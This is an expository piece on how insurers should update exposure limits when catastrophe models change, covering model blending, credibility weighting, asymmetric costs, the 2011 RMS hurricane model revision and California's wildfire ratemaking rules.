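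An insurer can't apply this formula directly to two versions of a catastrophe model. Vendors usually build a new version from the old data plus some more, so averaging the two versions counts the old data twice. If the vendor has corrected a programming error, the old figure should get no weight. It is better to weight each part of the revision separately. Suppose $40 million of the increase comes from corrected building records and $80 million from a disputed forecast of more storms. Accepting the corrections in full and half of the forecast gives a PML of $320 million and a cut of 22%.

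Averaging makes more sense when the models come from different vendors, a practice insurers call blending. *Catastrophe Model Blending* (Calder, Couper and Lo, 2013) points out that "50-50" can mean several things. Severity blending averages the losses at a given probability. If one model puts the 1-in-100 loss at 200 and another at 300, the blend is 250. Frequency blending averages the probabilities of a given loss, so if the models put the chance of losing 200 at 1% and 2%, the blend is 1.5%. In the insurer's case, frequency blending gives a PML of $303 million instead of $300 million, assuming that both models have the same Pareto exponent. The gap grows as the estimates get further apart. For estimates of $100 million and $500 million, severity blending still gives $300 million but frequency blending gives about $333 million. Calder and colleagues prefer frequency blending for adding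 up exposure across a company because it keeps the simulated events, so an insurer can see when one storm would hit several of its portfolios.

Blending models helps most when they rest on different data and theories, because their separate errors then partly cancel. It can't correct an error they share. Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* (2011) says the main source of uncertainty is the limited historical record, which all vendors use, and calls the best method of choosing weights "still unresolved". RMS's *A Weight on Your Mind* (2013) advises insurers to validate each model before blending, since averaging in a bad model can make the result worse.

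Guy Carpenter also recommends blending because it reduces the disruption when one vendor changes its model. If the insurer averaged four models that each gave $240 million and one rose to $360 million, the blend would be $270 million and the cut only 7%. This stability is useful if the revised model is wrong, but if it is right, the insurer's PML after the cut is still $333 million, a third above its limit.

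### How much weight a moving hazard requires

The simplest form of credibility theory assumes that the risk stays the same while evidence accumulates. Many hazards change, as when seas warm, builders put up houses in forests or criminals find new methods. Old evidence then loses value even if it was accurate at the time. The right weight for a new estimate depends on how much the hazard usually changes between estimates and how much error each estimate contains.

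Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, sets out the standard way to calculate the weight. Let D be the variance of the hazard's drift between readings, and M the variance of the error in each reading. A reading here means a new estimate of the hazard, such as the PML from a new model version. If the old estimate has an error variance of P when a new reading arrives, a weighted average that gives the reading a weight of K has an error variance of:

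(1 − K)² × P + K² × M

This is smallest when K = P / (P + M), which leaves an error variance of K × M. The hazard then drifts before the next reading, adding D, so the next P is K × M + D. After enough readings, P settles at a constant value. Dividing by M and writing s for the ratio D / M gives P / M = K + s. Substituting this into the expression for K produces the equation K² + sK − s = 0, whose positive solution is:

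K = (−s + √(s² + 4s)) / 2

The table applies the formula to the insurer, starting from the old PML of $240 million and treating the new $360 million as the latest reading. The last column assumes that the hazard has moved to its new level and stays there.

| s | Weight on new reading | Weighted PML ($m) | Cut in exposure | Readings needed to close 90% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 272 | 8% | 8 |
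| 1 | 0.62 | 314 | 20% | 3 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 350 | 29% | 1 |

When the hazard moves fast, s is large and the insurer should take most of the step at once, because its old estimate describes conditions that no longer exist. It should take a smaller step when noisy readings make s small, because much of the apparent change is probably error that the next reading will reverse. An insurer that skips a model version should give the next reading more weight (0.32 instead of 0.27 when s is 0.1), because twice as much drift will have built up since the last reading.

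The rule never discards old readings completely. With a weight of 0.62, the latest reading counts for 62% of the estimate, the one before for 24% and the one before that for 9%. The economist Milton Friedman used the same pattern in 1956 to describe how people forecast their income. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* traces how John Muth then worked out when it would be the best forecast. Actuaries have a version called evolutionary credibility. *An Observation-Driven State-Space Model for Claims Size Modeling* (2024) describes how, in this version, the weight on past claims can decay exponentially with age.

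### Jumps, biased readings and an unknown ratio

The formula assumes that the hazard moves in many small steps. After a sudden jump, a low weight leaves the estimate wrong for a long time. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) gives the example of a share whose average price jumps from $10 to $20. A forecaster who gives each day's price a weight of 0.2 predicts well before the jump but stays too low for days afterwards. With a higher weight, the forecasts catch up quickly but are less accurate while the average is steady. Vendors update US hurricane models roughly every two years, according to Gallin's *Re/insurers with own view of risk less impacted by model changes* (2018). An insurer that gives each update a weight of 0.27 would therefore need about 16 years to close 90% of the gap after a jump.

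The remedy is to raise the weight when a jump seems likely and lower it afterwards. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, a study of how people learn, sets the weight to Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ, where Ω is the probability that a jump has just happened and τ is the weight that would apply without one. If the insurer's usual weight is 0.27 and it puts the chance of a jump at 50%, the new weight is 0.64. Its PML estimate becomes $316 million, and the cut in exposure rises from 8% to 21%.

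Insurers have to use the reason for the revision to judge how likely a jump is. Imelda Powers, Guy Carpenter's chief catastrophe modeller, told Gallin that one extreme event can expose something the models had missed. Her examples include the storm surge from Hurricane Katrina and the way the ground liquefied in the Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand. In both cases, insurers' knowledge of the hazard changed suddenly but the physical hazard did not, so their old estimates deserved less weight than usual.

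Some risks change suddenly on a known date, as when a software release changes the risk of driverless cars overnight. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, models insurance for these cars with a separate term for each software version, so that crashes under an old version inform the estimate for a new one without counting as direct experience of it. Even with 648 crashes over 116 million miles, a city's own record received a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46. An insurer that pooled all versions would appear to have much more relevant experience than it did.

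Bias is harder to deal with because the formula assumes that errors are random and average out over many readings. If every version of a model overstates losses by 20%, the insurer's estimate will end up 20% too high whatever the weight, and a low weight only delays this. Agreement between vendors doesn't rule out bias, since they may rely on the same data, as they did in 2006. Claims experience can also mislead. *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) notes that claims may change because the insured property or outside conditions have changed, and recommends accounting for both when updating a rate.

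In practice, nobody knows s. An insurer sees perhaps ten model versions in 20 years, too few to separate drift from error with any confidence. Estimates of the error also vary widely. *Insurers should use multi-model approach to reduce catastrophe model uncertainty* (Canadian Underwriter, 2011) reports Guy Carpenter's figures for the plausible range, which are 60% to 190% of the modelled PML for a nationwide portfolio and 25% to 430% for a local one. For a modelled PML of $360 million, the nationwide range is $216 million to $684 million, which includes the old estimate. But two versions from the same vendor share many errors, which cancel when the insurer compares them, so the change between versions may be more reliable than either figure.

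Vendors don't agree on the size of the error either. *Property Catastrophe Model Blending*, a 2014 Casualty Actuarial Society seminar presentation, compares four models of Florida's residential hurricane risk. Their central estimates of the 1-in-100 loss are fairly close, from $47.5 billion to $62.1 billion. However, AIR's 95% uncertainty interval runs from $48.4 billion to $52.7 billion, and EQECAT's from $17.9 billion to $103.2 billion. An insurer that used these intervals to calculate s would get a very different weight from each vendor.

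When s is uncertain, a middle weight is the safest choice. If the insurer uses 0.62, the right weight for an s of 1, its typical error will be about 31% larger than with the best weight if s is really 0.1, and about 53% larger if s is really 10. The extreme weights can do worse. Using 0.92 when s is 0.1 makes the typical error 77% larger, and using 0.27 when s is 10 makes it three and a half times as large. Of these mistakes, reacting too little to a fast-moving hazard is by far the most damaging.

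### When underestimates cost more than overestimates

For an insurer, underestimating its PML is usually worse than overestimating it, but the calculations so far have treated the two errors as equally bad. An insurer that overestimates its PML turns away profitable business or buys reinsurance it didn't need, while one that underestimates it could be unable to pay claims after a disaster.

Suppose each $1 million of underestimate costs nine times as much as each $1 million of overestimate. Let F be the probability that the true PML is below the figure the insurer plans for. Raising that figure by $1 million saves nine units of cost with probability 1 − F and wastes one unit with probability F, so it is worth doing while 9 × (1 − F) > F, which holds until F reaches 0.9. The insurer should therefore plan for the 90th percentile of its PML estimates. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating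 Point Forecasts*, proves the general result, and *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) applies it to people who use forecasts to decide how much protection to buy.

For the example, assume that the insurer's uncertainty about the true PML follows a lognormal distribution with a median of $300 million and a sigma of 0.3. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the true figure is between $222 million and $405 million. The 90th percentile is:

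300 × e^(1.282 × 0.3) ≈ $441 million

Bringing this down to $250 million takes a 43% cut in exposure, more than the new model would require on its own. The margin depends on the uncertainty as well as the costs. With a sigma of 0.5, the 90th percentile would be $569 million. With the original sigma, the new model's figure of $360 million is at about the 73rd percentile, so an insurer that plans for it behaves as if underestimates cost 2.7 times as much as overestimates. Its managers can ask whether they believe that ratio.

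The nine-to-one ratio is a judgement about who should bear which cost. Overestimates hurt homeowners through higher premiums or lost cover, while underestimates hurt policyholders with unpaid claims and the other companies that support a guaranty fund. The cost may not be proportional to the size of the error, because the last $1 million before insolvency matters more than the first. Safety margins for AI thresholds rest on the same reasoning, but the harms are harder to measure.

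Insurers can also add caution twice. A board that chose 1-in-250 instead of 1-in-100 because it distrusted the model has already allowed for underestimates, and planning for the 90th percentile would allow for them again. To prevent this, the insurer should record its central estimate and its margin separately, here $300 million and $141 million. Modellers also need to state which statistic they are supplying. As Gneiting explains, a request for a "best" forecast is ambiguous, because the mean, the median and the 90th percentile are each best under a different penalty for errors.

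### Ignoring small changes

When an insurer changes a limit, underwriters need new instructions, brokers need new quotes, and some customers lose their cover. Insurers can avoid frequent adjustments with a dead band, a range within which they leave the limit alone. Powers made a similar point to Gallin, saying that not every update requires a wholesale change in an insurer's view of risk.

A dead band fails if the insurer compares each new version only with the last one. Suppose it ignores changes below 10%, and five versions in a row each raise the PML by 8%. None of them triggers a review, but together they take the PML from $240 million to $353 million, a 47% increase. The insurer would avoid this by measuring changes from the estimate it used when it last set the limit, because the second version would bring the total increase to 17% and trigger a review.

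The band also loosens the tolerance unless the insurer allows for it. With a limit of $250 million and a 10% band, the PML could reach $275 million before the insurer acted, so the effective tolerance would be 27.5% of surplus. To keep it at 25%, the insurer could set its working limit at $227 million, since a 10% rise from there would bring the PML to about $250 million. In the example, the insurer would have to reduce exposure by about 5% even before the new model arrived, in return for adjusting less often.

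The width of the band should reflect the noise in the estimates. If the PML routinely moves by 8% between versions for no lasting reason, a 5% band will trigger reviews constantly. The band should also apply equally to increases and reductions. After 2006, underwriters were quicker to adopt higher hurricane estimates than lower ones, and a band that filtered out only reductions would make that habit permanent.

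### Whether holding the tolerance fixed is arbitrary

A critic could object that the tolerance depended on the old model from the start. The board may have chosen 25% at 1-in-250 because it was a round number that allowed the business it wanted, which had a PML of about $240 million under the old model. Had the model given $360 million, the board might have settled on 36%. On this view, raising the limit now respects what the board wanted, while cutting exposure by 31% enforces a limit chosen to fit the old model's results.

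Investors' behaviour in 2011 gives the objection some support. RMS's new hurricane model roughly doubled the expected losses of catastrophe bonds, but Nakada reports that the bonds continued to trade at the old prices. A bond with an expected loss of 1% under the old model paid about 7% a year, or twice the expected loss plus 5%. Under the new model its expected loss was 2%, and investors still accepted 7%, which was now the expected loss plus 5%. Nakada, who ran a division of RMS that served these investors, argues that the old multiple of two had included a cushion for model error. Insurers had commonly added a margin to the old model's results too, and many thought the new version needed less. Anyone who added the old margin to the new estimate would have counted the same risk twice.

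Insurers should remove a cushion of this kind when the reason for it disappears. Suppose the board was willing to lose $280 million but set the limit at $250 million because it expected true losses to be 12% above the old model's figures. If the new model corrects that underestimate, the limit should rise to $280 million, and the necessary cut falls from 31% to 22%. This is still recalibration, because the amount of harm the board will accept has not changed. But the insurer needs evidence of the cushion that predates the revision, such as board minutes, since anyone who dislikes the new estimate can claim afterwards that the old limit contained one.

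There is also an economic argument for raising the tolerance. When the hazard rises, safety becomes more expensive, and people usually buy less of something when its price goes up. A board that weighed the costs again might reasonably settle on 28% or 30%. The argument does not justify 36%, because at that level the insurer would buy no additional safety.

Losing a quarter of the surplus would do the same damage to the insurer and its customers as it would have before the model changed, and policyholders and lenders may have relied on the promise that it would happen no more than once in 250 years. The new model changes only the cost of keeping that promise. Cost can be a good reason to alter the tolerance, but the board should then decide openly to accept more risk, knowing what it would cost to keep the current tolerance. Holding the tolerance fixed until then ensures that the insurer doesn't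 accept more risk just because its model was updated.

One way to test the objection is to reverse the revision. If the PML had fallen from $240 million to $160 million, would the board have tightened its tolerance to 16%? A board that would instead have used the room to sell more policies does not believe that its tolerance should follow the model. It uses that argument only to allow more risk, so its limit will rise with every bad surprise and never come down.

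## How fast to move: the 2011 revision of the RMS hurricane model

Once an insurer has accepted a new estimate and decided how much to cut, it has to decide how soon. Users of RMS's US hurricane model faced that decision on 28 February 2011, when RMS released version 11. In the portfolios RMS had tested, modelled losses typically rose by 20% to 100%. Most insurers were in no hurry to adopt the new figures, though the next hurricane season was three months away. Two years later, RMS reversed part of the increase.

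### What changed in version 11

The revision raised the 1-in-100 loss for the industry as a whole by 51%. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance's *Implementation of Model change and On Going Issues* (2012) points out that it also made the old 1-in-100 loss 150% more likely, turning it into a 1-in-40 loss. Managers who heard only the 51% figure could easily underestimate the change.

About 8 of the 51 percentage points came from wind and building damage, 13 from storm surge and 30 from RMS's five-year forecast of hurricane frequency, which it calls medium-term rates. The evidence was much better for some of these parts than for others.

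The new wind calculations had the best support. Hurricanes weaken over land because they no longer draw energy from warm water, but few storms had left detailed records of how quickly, so the old version applied the same range of decay rates everywhere. *External catastrophe Model validation* (Lloyd's, 2012) explains that RMS filled the gap by simulating more than 1,000 years of landfalls and published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. Muir-Wood wrote that the simulations linked a storm's decay to its size, its speed and the terrain. In the new version, some storms stayed dangerous much farther inland. "Basically, this makes Ohio a coastal state," a reinsurance broker said in PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Cat Model Revision Ignites a Windstorm* (2011).

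RMS also had data on more than $2 billion of claims from Hurricane Ike, which struck Texas in 2008. *RMS Version 2011 Atlantic Hurricane Models Update* (Kistler, 2011) reports that roofs had failed at lower wind speeds than expected from building codes. Loss estimates rose most for inland and commercial property, especially in Texas. Other changes to the wind calculations lowered the estimates for some coastal areas.

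The old version calculated storm surge only from a hurricane's characteristics at landfall. Hurricane Katrina had weakened to Category 3 by then but brought the surge of a Category 5 storm. Version 11 simulated the wind and water over the storm's whole life, which raised the amount that surge added to the 1-in-100 wind loss from 3% to 12%. Part of this depended on an assumption about "leakage", the flood damage that insurers end up paying for under policies that cover only wind.

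The medium-term rates were the largest and most disputed part of the increase. RMS still expected about 20% more landfalls than the long-term average, but it raised its estimate for major hurricanes from 22% to 39% above average. AIR based its estimate on past years with a warm Atlantic and expected 10% more landfalls overall. For major hurricanes on Florida's east coast, RMS expected 61% more than average and AIR expected 13% more.

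Florida's review commission approved the wind model but does not examine storm surge or medium-term rates. Its approval therefore covered changes that accounted for only 8 points of the 51-point increase. For an insurer of inland commercial buildings, the wind calculations could account for far more of the increase, so it would have had less reason to wait.

### How insurers and rating agencies responded

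RMS had spent a year preparing its clients, but its early figures were for the industry as a whole. GC Capital Ideas' *2011 Reinsurance Renewal Rates* (2011) warned that changes for individual portfolios could vary by more than 100%, so an insurer could not plan precisely until it had run the model.

In May, many insurers were still testing version 11, according to Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011). Allstate said the release had not changed what the company was doing. XL Insurance ran its portfolio through version 11 and its own models and found no impact. Lexington Insurance adopted the new version early. One of its executives told Banham, in *Model Mayhem*, that the company needed more capital for the same business and was discussing less cover, higher premiums and different deductibles with customers.

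Some companies barely reacted, partly because insurers had commonly added margins, called loadings, to the old model's results. Suppose a reinsurer had added 25% to an old loss estimate of $100 million, giving $125 million. If version 11 gave $151 million and the reinsurer dropped the loading, its estimate would rise by 21%, not 51%. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance expected companies with such loadings to reduce them, while those that used the raw output would see the full increase. A loading offsets the increase when losses are checked against a limit only if the insurer had used the loading to set that limit. An insurer that added 25% when pricing contracts but compared the raw figure with its limit would still be in breach.

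The rating agency A.M. Best became more patient during the year. In January it told Guy Carpenter that it would grant no grace period. In March one of its analysts told PropertyCasualty360 that the agency did not intend to downgrade a company automatically because of a model change. An insurer could buy more reinsurance or present a plan to reduce its exposure. If an insurer had not yet run a model likely to raise its losses significantly, A.M. Best would multiply the insurer's old probable maximum loss (PML) by a factor in the meantime. By late May, A.M. Best (2011) had changed no insurer's rating solely because of version 11, though it had given a negative outlook to some companies whose capital had already shrunk and whose own view of their risk had worsened.

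Standard & Poor's acted faster on catastrophe bonds. On 18 April it put 17 of them on watch for a possible downgrade, before it had new results for each bond. Insurance Journal's *S&P Puts 17 Cat Bonds on CreditWatch/Negative Due to RMS Model Change* (2011) reported that the agency expected to finish by the end of May. It announced its first decisions on 12 July, and by then it gave the number of bonds as 16. Artemis' *S&P downgrades five more catastrophe bonds on hurricane model update* reports the remaining decisions, made later that month. In all, the agency downgraded 11 bonds, nine by one notch and two by two, and left five unchanged. Artemis criticised it for leaving the market in doubt for three months when investors had long since drawn their own conclusions.

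The agency considered results from AIR's model as well as RMS's, at least for the first ten bonds, but it did not review bonds that AIR had originally modelled. Nakada pointed out that two identical bonds could therefore have different ratings if their sponsors had chosen different vendors. Sponsors could avoid the higher estimate by choosing a vendor other than RMS. RMS had modelled nearly a third of the outstanding US hurricane bonds when version 11 came out. Artemis' *AIR Worldwide dominates catastrophe bond risk modelling in 2011* reports that RMS then modelled only one more catastrophe bond that year, which covered earthquakes, while AIR worked on 16 deals.

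A few bonds already had a procedure for model changes. A Montana Re bond required the latest RMS model at each periodic reset, when the sponsor recalculates the size of loss at which investors start to pay. Standard & Poor's cut the bond's rating by two notches but expected to restore it at the next reset if no covered disaster happened first (Insurance Journal, 2011). Investors had agreed in advance how and when a new model would change the loss threshold, so nobody needed to negotiate a transition.

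### Prices and cover in 2011 and 2012

US property catastrophe reinsurance prices fell by an average of 7.5% in January 2011, before RMS released the revised model. According to Guy Carpenter's *Catastrophe Modeling* (2012), they then rose between April and July, and reinsurers generally reported increases of 5% to 10%. Munich Re's US business reported increases of slightly more than 10% for large customers.

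Version 11 was only one possible cause. A severe earthquake hit Christchurch, New Zealand, six days before its release, and Japan's earthquake and tsunami came 11 days after. ProgramBusiness' *Guy Carpenter* (2011) reports that reinsurers' capital fell 4.4% in the first quarter. Prices rose by 20% to more than 100% in Australia and New Zealand, where a US hurricane model had no direct bearing on the risk.

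The timing also suggests that disasters did more than the model to raise average prices. Prices began rising before reinsurers had fully incorporated version 11. They had by January 2012, but Guy Carpenter found that prices then depended more on how much cover reinsurers were willing to sell. Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, told PropertyCasualty360 that version 11 "wasn't the driving factor" many had expected in that month's renewals.

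The model's effect is easier to see by region. Reinsurance prices rose most for insurers with a lot of property in Texas and the Gulf states, where version 11 had sharply raised estimated losses. Worldwide disasters alone would not explain that pattern. A Florida insurance agent told Banham that insurers had stopped offering to cover one of a client's inland buildings, which would have had plenty of options a month earlier. An agent in New York, however, heard mostly of increases around 5%.

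By May 2012 some insurers were turning down properties that had been profitable for years. Wayne Forest, president of a trade association for agents who underwrite on insurers' behalf, complained to PropertyCasualty360 that a computer program was taking over the underwriter's job. He expected prices in catastrophe-prone areas to rise by 3% to 4%, and by as much as 10% in some cases. Some properties moved to surplus lines insurers, which specialise in risks that standard companies decline, and those insurers now carried the hurricane risk.

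Years of profit are weak evidence against a higher estimate of a rare loss. If a property has a 1% chance of a ruinous loss each year, it has an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without one. At 2% a year, the chance is still 67%. Twenty years without a ruinous loss are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely at the lower risk. An underwriter who knows that a building has a new roof or stands on high ground has a better reason to question the model.

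### The partial reversal in 2013

RMS refused to soften version 11 merely because clients found it hard to use, but new evidence led it to lower some estimates in version 13, released in July 2013. PropertyCasualty360 (2013) reported that RMS now expected fewer landfalls over the next five years, though still more than the average since 1900. Claire Souch, an RMS vice president, told Carrier Management (2013) that the growing number of Atlantic hurricanes was "not translating directly" into landfalls. Years earlier, RMS researchers had found in the data that the number of hurricanes was only weakly related to the number of landfalls. RMS also assumed less leakage in version 13 because insurers had tightened their policy wording and claims handling.

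A broker quoted in GlobeSt's *Why Insurance Rates Will Decline in 2014* (2013) thought the decreases could reach double digits and would affect most of Florida, the Gulf coast and the mid-Atlantic states. Commercial properties with flood cover were an exception, because their modelled surge losses rose. Insurance Insider's *RMS v13 lifts Florida long-term hurricane risk amid overall fall* reports that the long-term estimate for Florida also rose.

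The main reductions therefore came in the parts of version 11 that insurers had trusted least. Guy Carpenter found in 2012 that many were using long-term hurricane rates and replacing RMS's leakage assumptions with their own. Insurers who had adopted the new wind calculations but not the other changes had less to undo in 2013. Their caution was reasonable in 2011 because there was little evidence for the medium-term rates. Version 13 adds only a little support for that caution, since two more seasons with few landfalls are weak evidence about the true rate.

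### The complaint that nothing had changed

Michael Kerner, who ran Zurich's North American corporate business, made a common complaint to Insurance Journal. He said his company had essentially the same portfolio as the day before: "Nothing has changed but the model tells me that something has changed." He called Standard & Poor's bond watch "a silly thing" for the same reason.

Kerner was right that the release had not made Zurich's buildings any more likely to blow down, which is a good argument against cancelling policies in a panic. If version 11 was correct about inland winds, the company had already carried the higher risk for years.

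Kerner's complaint is a poor argument for leaving the limit alone. An insurer can't observe its true risk, so it has to compare an estimate with its tolerance. If an unchanged portfolio were a reason to ignore a new estimate, no discovery about hurricanes could change a limit. A homeowner who learns that the wiring is faulty has the same house as before, but leaving the wiring in place is now a choice. A bond rating is also an opinion about how likely investors are to lose money, and it should change when the best estimate does. The complaint is weakest for the medium-term rates, because RMS was claiming there that the hazard itself had risen above its long-term level.

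Bryon Ehrhart of the reinsurance broker Aon Benfield raised a better objection in PropertyCasualty360 (2011). He said the new model's average annual losses for the industry were twice the historical average since 1992, adjusted for inflation and growth in insured property. That record starts with Hurricane Andrew and includes 2004 and 2005, so it does not cover a quiet period. Some excess is normal, because a short record omits many possible disasters. For Florida homes at long-term hurricane rates, version 11's average wind losses were 30% above those from historical storms, close to the 27% for the model from AIR, a competitor. Much of the doubling therefore probably came from the medium-term rates, storm surge and other regions. Ehrhart's comparison gave insurers a reason to question those parts first.

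### Immediate adoption or a transition

An insurer that delays cutting its exposure is knowingly taking more risk than its board has accepted. The insurer in the earlier example has a limit of $250 million on its 1-in-250 loss, and the new model raises the estimate of that loss from $240 million to $360 million. If the new estimate is right and large losses follow the same Pareto tail as before, the chance of losing $250 million or more depends on how quickly the insurer cuts its exposure.

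| Response | First season | Second season | Either season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 31% before the first season | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.80% |
| Cut 17% before the first season and reach 31% before the second | 0.53% | 0.40% | 0.92% |
| Wait two seasons | 0.69% | 0.69% | 1.38% |

The two-step plan adds 0.12 percentage points to the risk over two seasons, about a fifth of what waiting adds. The insurer could remove most of this added risk with temporary reinsurance. After the first cut, its 1-in-250 loss is $300 million, so it needs $50 million of cover to return to its limit. At the traditional price of a hurricane bond, one season's cover would cost about $3 million.

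Immediate adoption has drawbacks that the table leaves out. An insurer can't sell its policies on an exchange, so a sudden cut in exposure means refusing renewals or buying reinsurance at the current market price. If the next model version lowers the estimate, the insurer may want back the customers it turned away. Lawmakers may also block the cut, as Florida's did after Hurricane Andrew.

These costs grow if many companies follow one vendor. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* describes systemic risk as danger arising from how the parts of a system interact, even when each part works well. Its example is the market for mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis, where companies used much the same models, which rating agencies had made standard. Similarly, when a widely used hurricane model raises its estimates, insurers could all seek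 more reinsurance just as reinsurers, looking at the same estimates, offer less.

Guy Carpenter warned of that combination in January 2011, but reinsurers' varied responses and ample capital helped prevent a shortage. Many reinsurers used several models and made their own adjustments. Insurers had less freedom because most could not afford licences for all three major models, and some had built RMS's output into their underwriting systems and exposure limits. A rating agency that had demanded full adoption by June would have pushed them all into the reinsurance market at the same time.

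A slow pace can also become a habit that favours business. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance described a break-in period of one to two years for "harsher" models and immediate adoption for "lighter" ones. After the 2006 forecasts, underwriters had done the reverse. Reinsurance was scarce in 2006 but plentiful in early 2011, when competition made it hard to raise prices. Market conditions seem to have influenced the pace at least as much as the evidence did. An insurer can limit their influence by fixing its timetable before it knows whether the next version will raise or lower its estimated losses.

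### What an acceptable transition needs

A transition needs an end date, or it becomes a way of raising the tolerance without saying so. A.M. Best asked insurers to incorporate new versions "as soon as practical", which a reluctant company could stretch for years. For hurricanes, the date should fall before the season opens on 1 June, since a cut completed in December comes too late for that year's season. Policies usually run for a year, so an insurer that starts in February can't reach every renewal by June, but it can by the following June. The board should extend the date only for a stated reason, such as an error the vendor has confirmed, and should record how much extra risk the extension allows.

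Until that date, the insurer needs an interim limit tighter than its current position. In the two-step plan, the limit would be a 1-in-250 loss of $300 million for the first season. The old model can't be used to check compliance, because it shows no breach. A.M. Best's temporary factor addressed this problem for companies that had not yet run version 11. A rough factor may be far off for a particular portfolio, but it is better than assuming no change.

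The insurer should also stop adding exposure where the breach is worst, which for many in 2011 meant Texas. Each new policy there increases the risk during the transition and the number of customers the insurer will later have to drop. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, applied a weaker version of this rule. *RDS framework update to Lloyd's Managing Agents* (Maynard, 2011) told members that the US windstorm losses in Lloyd's standard disaster scenarios would stay the same for 2012 and 2013 while Lloyd's reviewed its whole method. However, Lloyd's would consider the changed view of risk when a member asked to exceed the exposure guidelines. That made exceptions harder to justify, but a member within the guidelines could still add property in Texas up to the old limit.

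## When rules keep an old estimate in force: wildfire and flood insurance

In 2011 insurers could decide how quickly to adopt RMS's new hurricane estimates, but until December 2024 California required home insurers to calculate the wildfire part of their premiums from past losses, however much the hazard had changed. In federal flood insurance, the government has accepted a new estimate of the risk, but the law limits how fast premiums can rise to match it. Both rules limit prices instead of exposure, and a price limit can become outdated in the same way as a ceiling on insured value.

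### Twenty years of past losses

Under Proposition 103, which California voters passed in 1988, insurers need the state insurance commissioner's approval to change their home insurance rates. The California Code of Regulations' *Catastrophe Adjustment* required them to use average catastrophe losses over at least 20 years instead of any single year's losses. Each year counted for no more than 5% of the average, which protected homeowners from paying for one terrible fire season all at once. Giving the latest year little weight is sensible because wildfire losses vary so much.

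The trouble is that a long average trails a hazard that keeps rising. Suppose the expected wildfire loss per home grows by 5% a year and will be L next year. The average over the previous 20 years is:

(L / 20) × (1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + … + 1/1.05²⁰) ≈ 0.62 × L

The premium then covers 62% of the expected loss, which is about what the hazard was ten years earlier. To catch up, the insurer would have to raise the wildfire part of the premium by 60%. Waiting doesn't help, because next year's average will also be 38% too low if the growth continues. At 2% growth the average would cover 82% of the expected loss, and at 8% only 49%. A 10-year average would cover 77% at 5% growth, but one disastrous year would count for twice as much.

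An average of past losses can be wrong for years even when the hazard is steady. In *Use of Catastrophe Models in California Homeowners Ratemaking Formula*, Watkins and Lee (2022) simulated premiums for about 750,000 homes under the state's rule and under a wildfire model from CoreLogic (now Cotality). The model's rate stayed at about $0.70 per $1,000 of insured value. The rate under the state's rule fell from $0.51 in 2010 to $0.41 in 2016 because few severe fires had occurred. After the fires of 2017 and 2018, it rose by 83% to $0.74, 6% above the model's rate.

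Two associations of insurers paid for the study, and it assumes that CoreLogic's model is right, so it can't show whether $0.70 was the correct rate. But the swings in the historical rate don't depend on that assumption. A rule meant to keep premiums stable led to years of reductions and then a large increase, while the simulated risk hardly changed.

### How insurers withdrew

The wildfires of 2017 and 2018 destroyed or damaged more than 20,000 buildings. Watkins and Lee cite an estimate that the fires cost California's home insurers about twice their combined underwriting profits from the previous 26 years. Some companies more than doubled their forecasts of catastrophe losses.

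Proposition 103 regulates prices but does not require insurers to cover every home, so an insurer that considers the permitted premium too low can stop selling. The reason to stop is strongest where houses meet forest or brush. In several years of the simulation, the historical method undercharged those homes by more than $300 on average, and other homes by at most $26. An insurer that took on more of the high-risk homes did not get a higher rate until a large fire entered its record.

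Allstate stopped selling new home policies in California in 2022 and later sought to raise rates by an average of 34%, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk to Get First Cat Model Under Review for Insurance Ratemaking* (2025). State Farm also stopped accepting new customers. Many homeowners turned to the FAIR Plan, the state's insurer of last resort, which added 35,000 to 50,000 policies a quarter from 2024 to September 2025.

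The averaging rule was one of several reasons insurers withdrew. California also barred them from including reinsurance costs in premiums, and rebuilding had become more expensive. Consumer Watchdog (2024), an advocacy group that opposed the reforms, argued that the industry had created the shortage itself. Still, cover disappeared largely in places where the old rule would have underpriced it most.

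### The new rules for wildfire models

On 12 December 2024, California began allowing insurers to use wildfire models in setting home insurance rates, under the California Code of Regulations' *Use of Catastrophe Models*. An insurer must show that its model uses the best available science and accounts for measures that reduce risk, such as clearing vegetation. Insurers must also commit to cover more homes in "distressed" areas, where wildfire risk has made insurance hard to find. A major insurer's share of the market in those areas must be at least 85% of its share statewide, according to the California Department of Insurance's *In a California “first,” Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation* (2024).

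The size of an insurer's commitment depends on which option it chooses. The California Department of Insurance's *Residential Insurer Commitment Pursuant to California Code of Regulation §2644.4.8* (2025) counts 1,472,000 insured homes in distressed areas. An insurer with 10% of the statewide market but only 6% in those areas, or 88,320 homes, would need another 36,800 to reach 8.5%. The form also lets an insurer commit to 5% growth there, which would take only 4,416 more homes. Mercury, the first company to win approval under the new rules, promised more than 38,000 new policies in the long term but only about 6,000 in the first two years, according to the department's *Mercury Insurance and CSAA Expand Homeowners Coverage* (2025).

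California can review a model before insurers use it. The California Code of Regulations' *Pre-Application Required Information Determination ("PRID") Procedure* sets out a review to determine what information about the model an insurer must submit with its rate application. The review does not certify the model as accurate, whereas Florida's commission votes on whether a model is acceptable. The result is valid for four years but lapses if the vendor makes substantive changes to the model, which then require a new review. This prevents insurers from relying on an old review for a changed model, but it also gives them a reason to keep using the old version.

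The department finished its review of Verisk's model in July 2025. It also completed reviews of models from Karen Clark & Company and from Moody's, which now owns RMS. In November 2025, Cotality petitioned for a review. Its model had reached version 25.1 by then, but the department's public webinar five months earlier had covered version 22.1.

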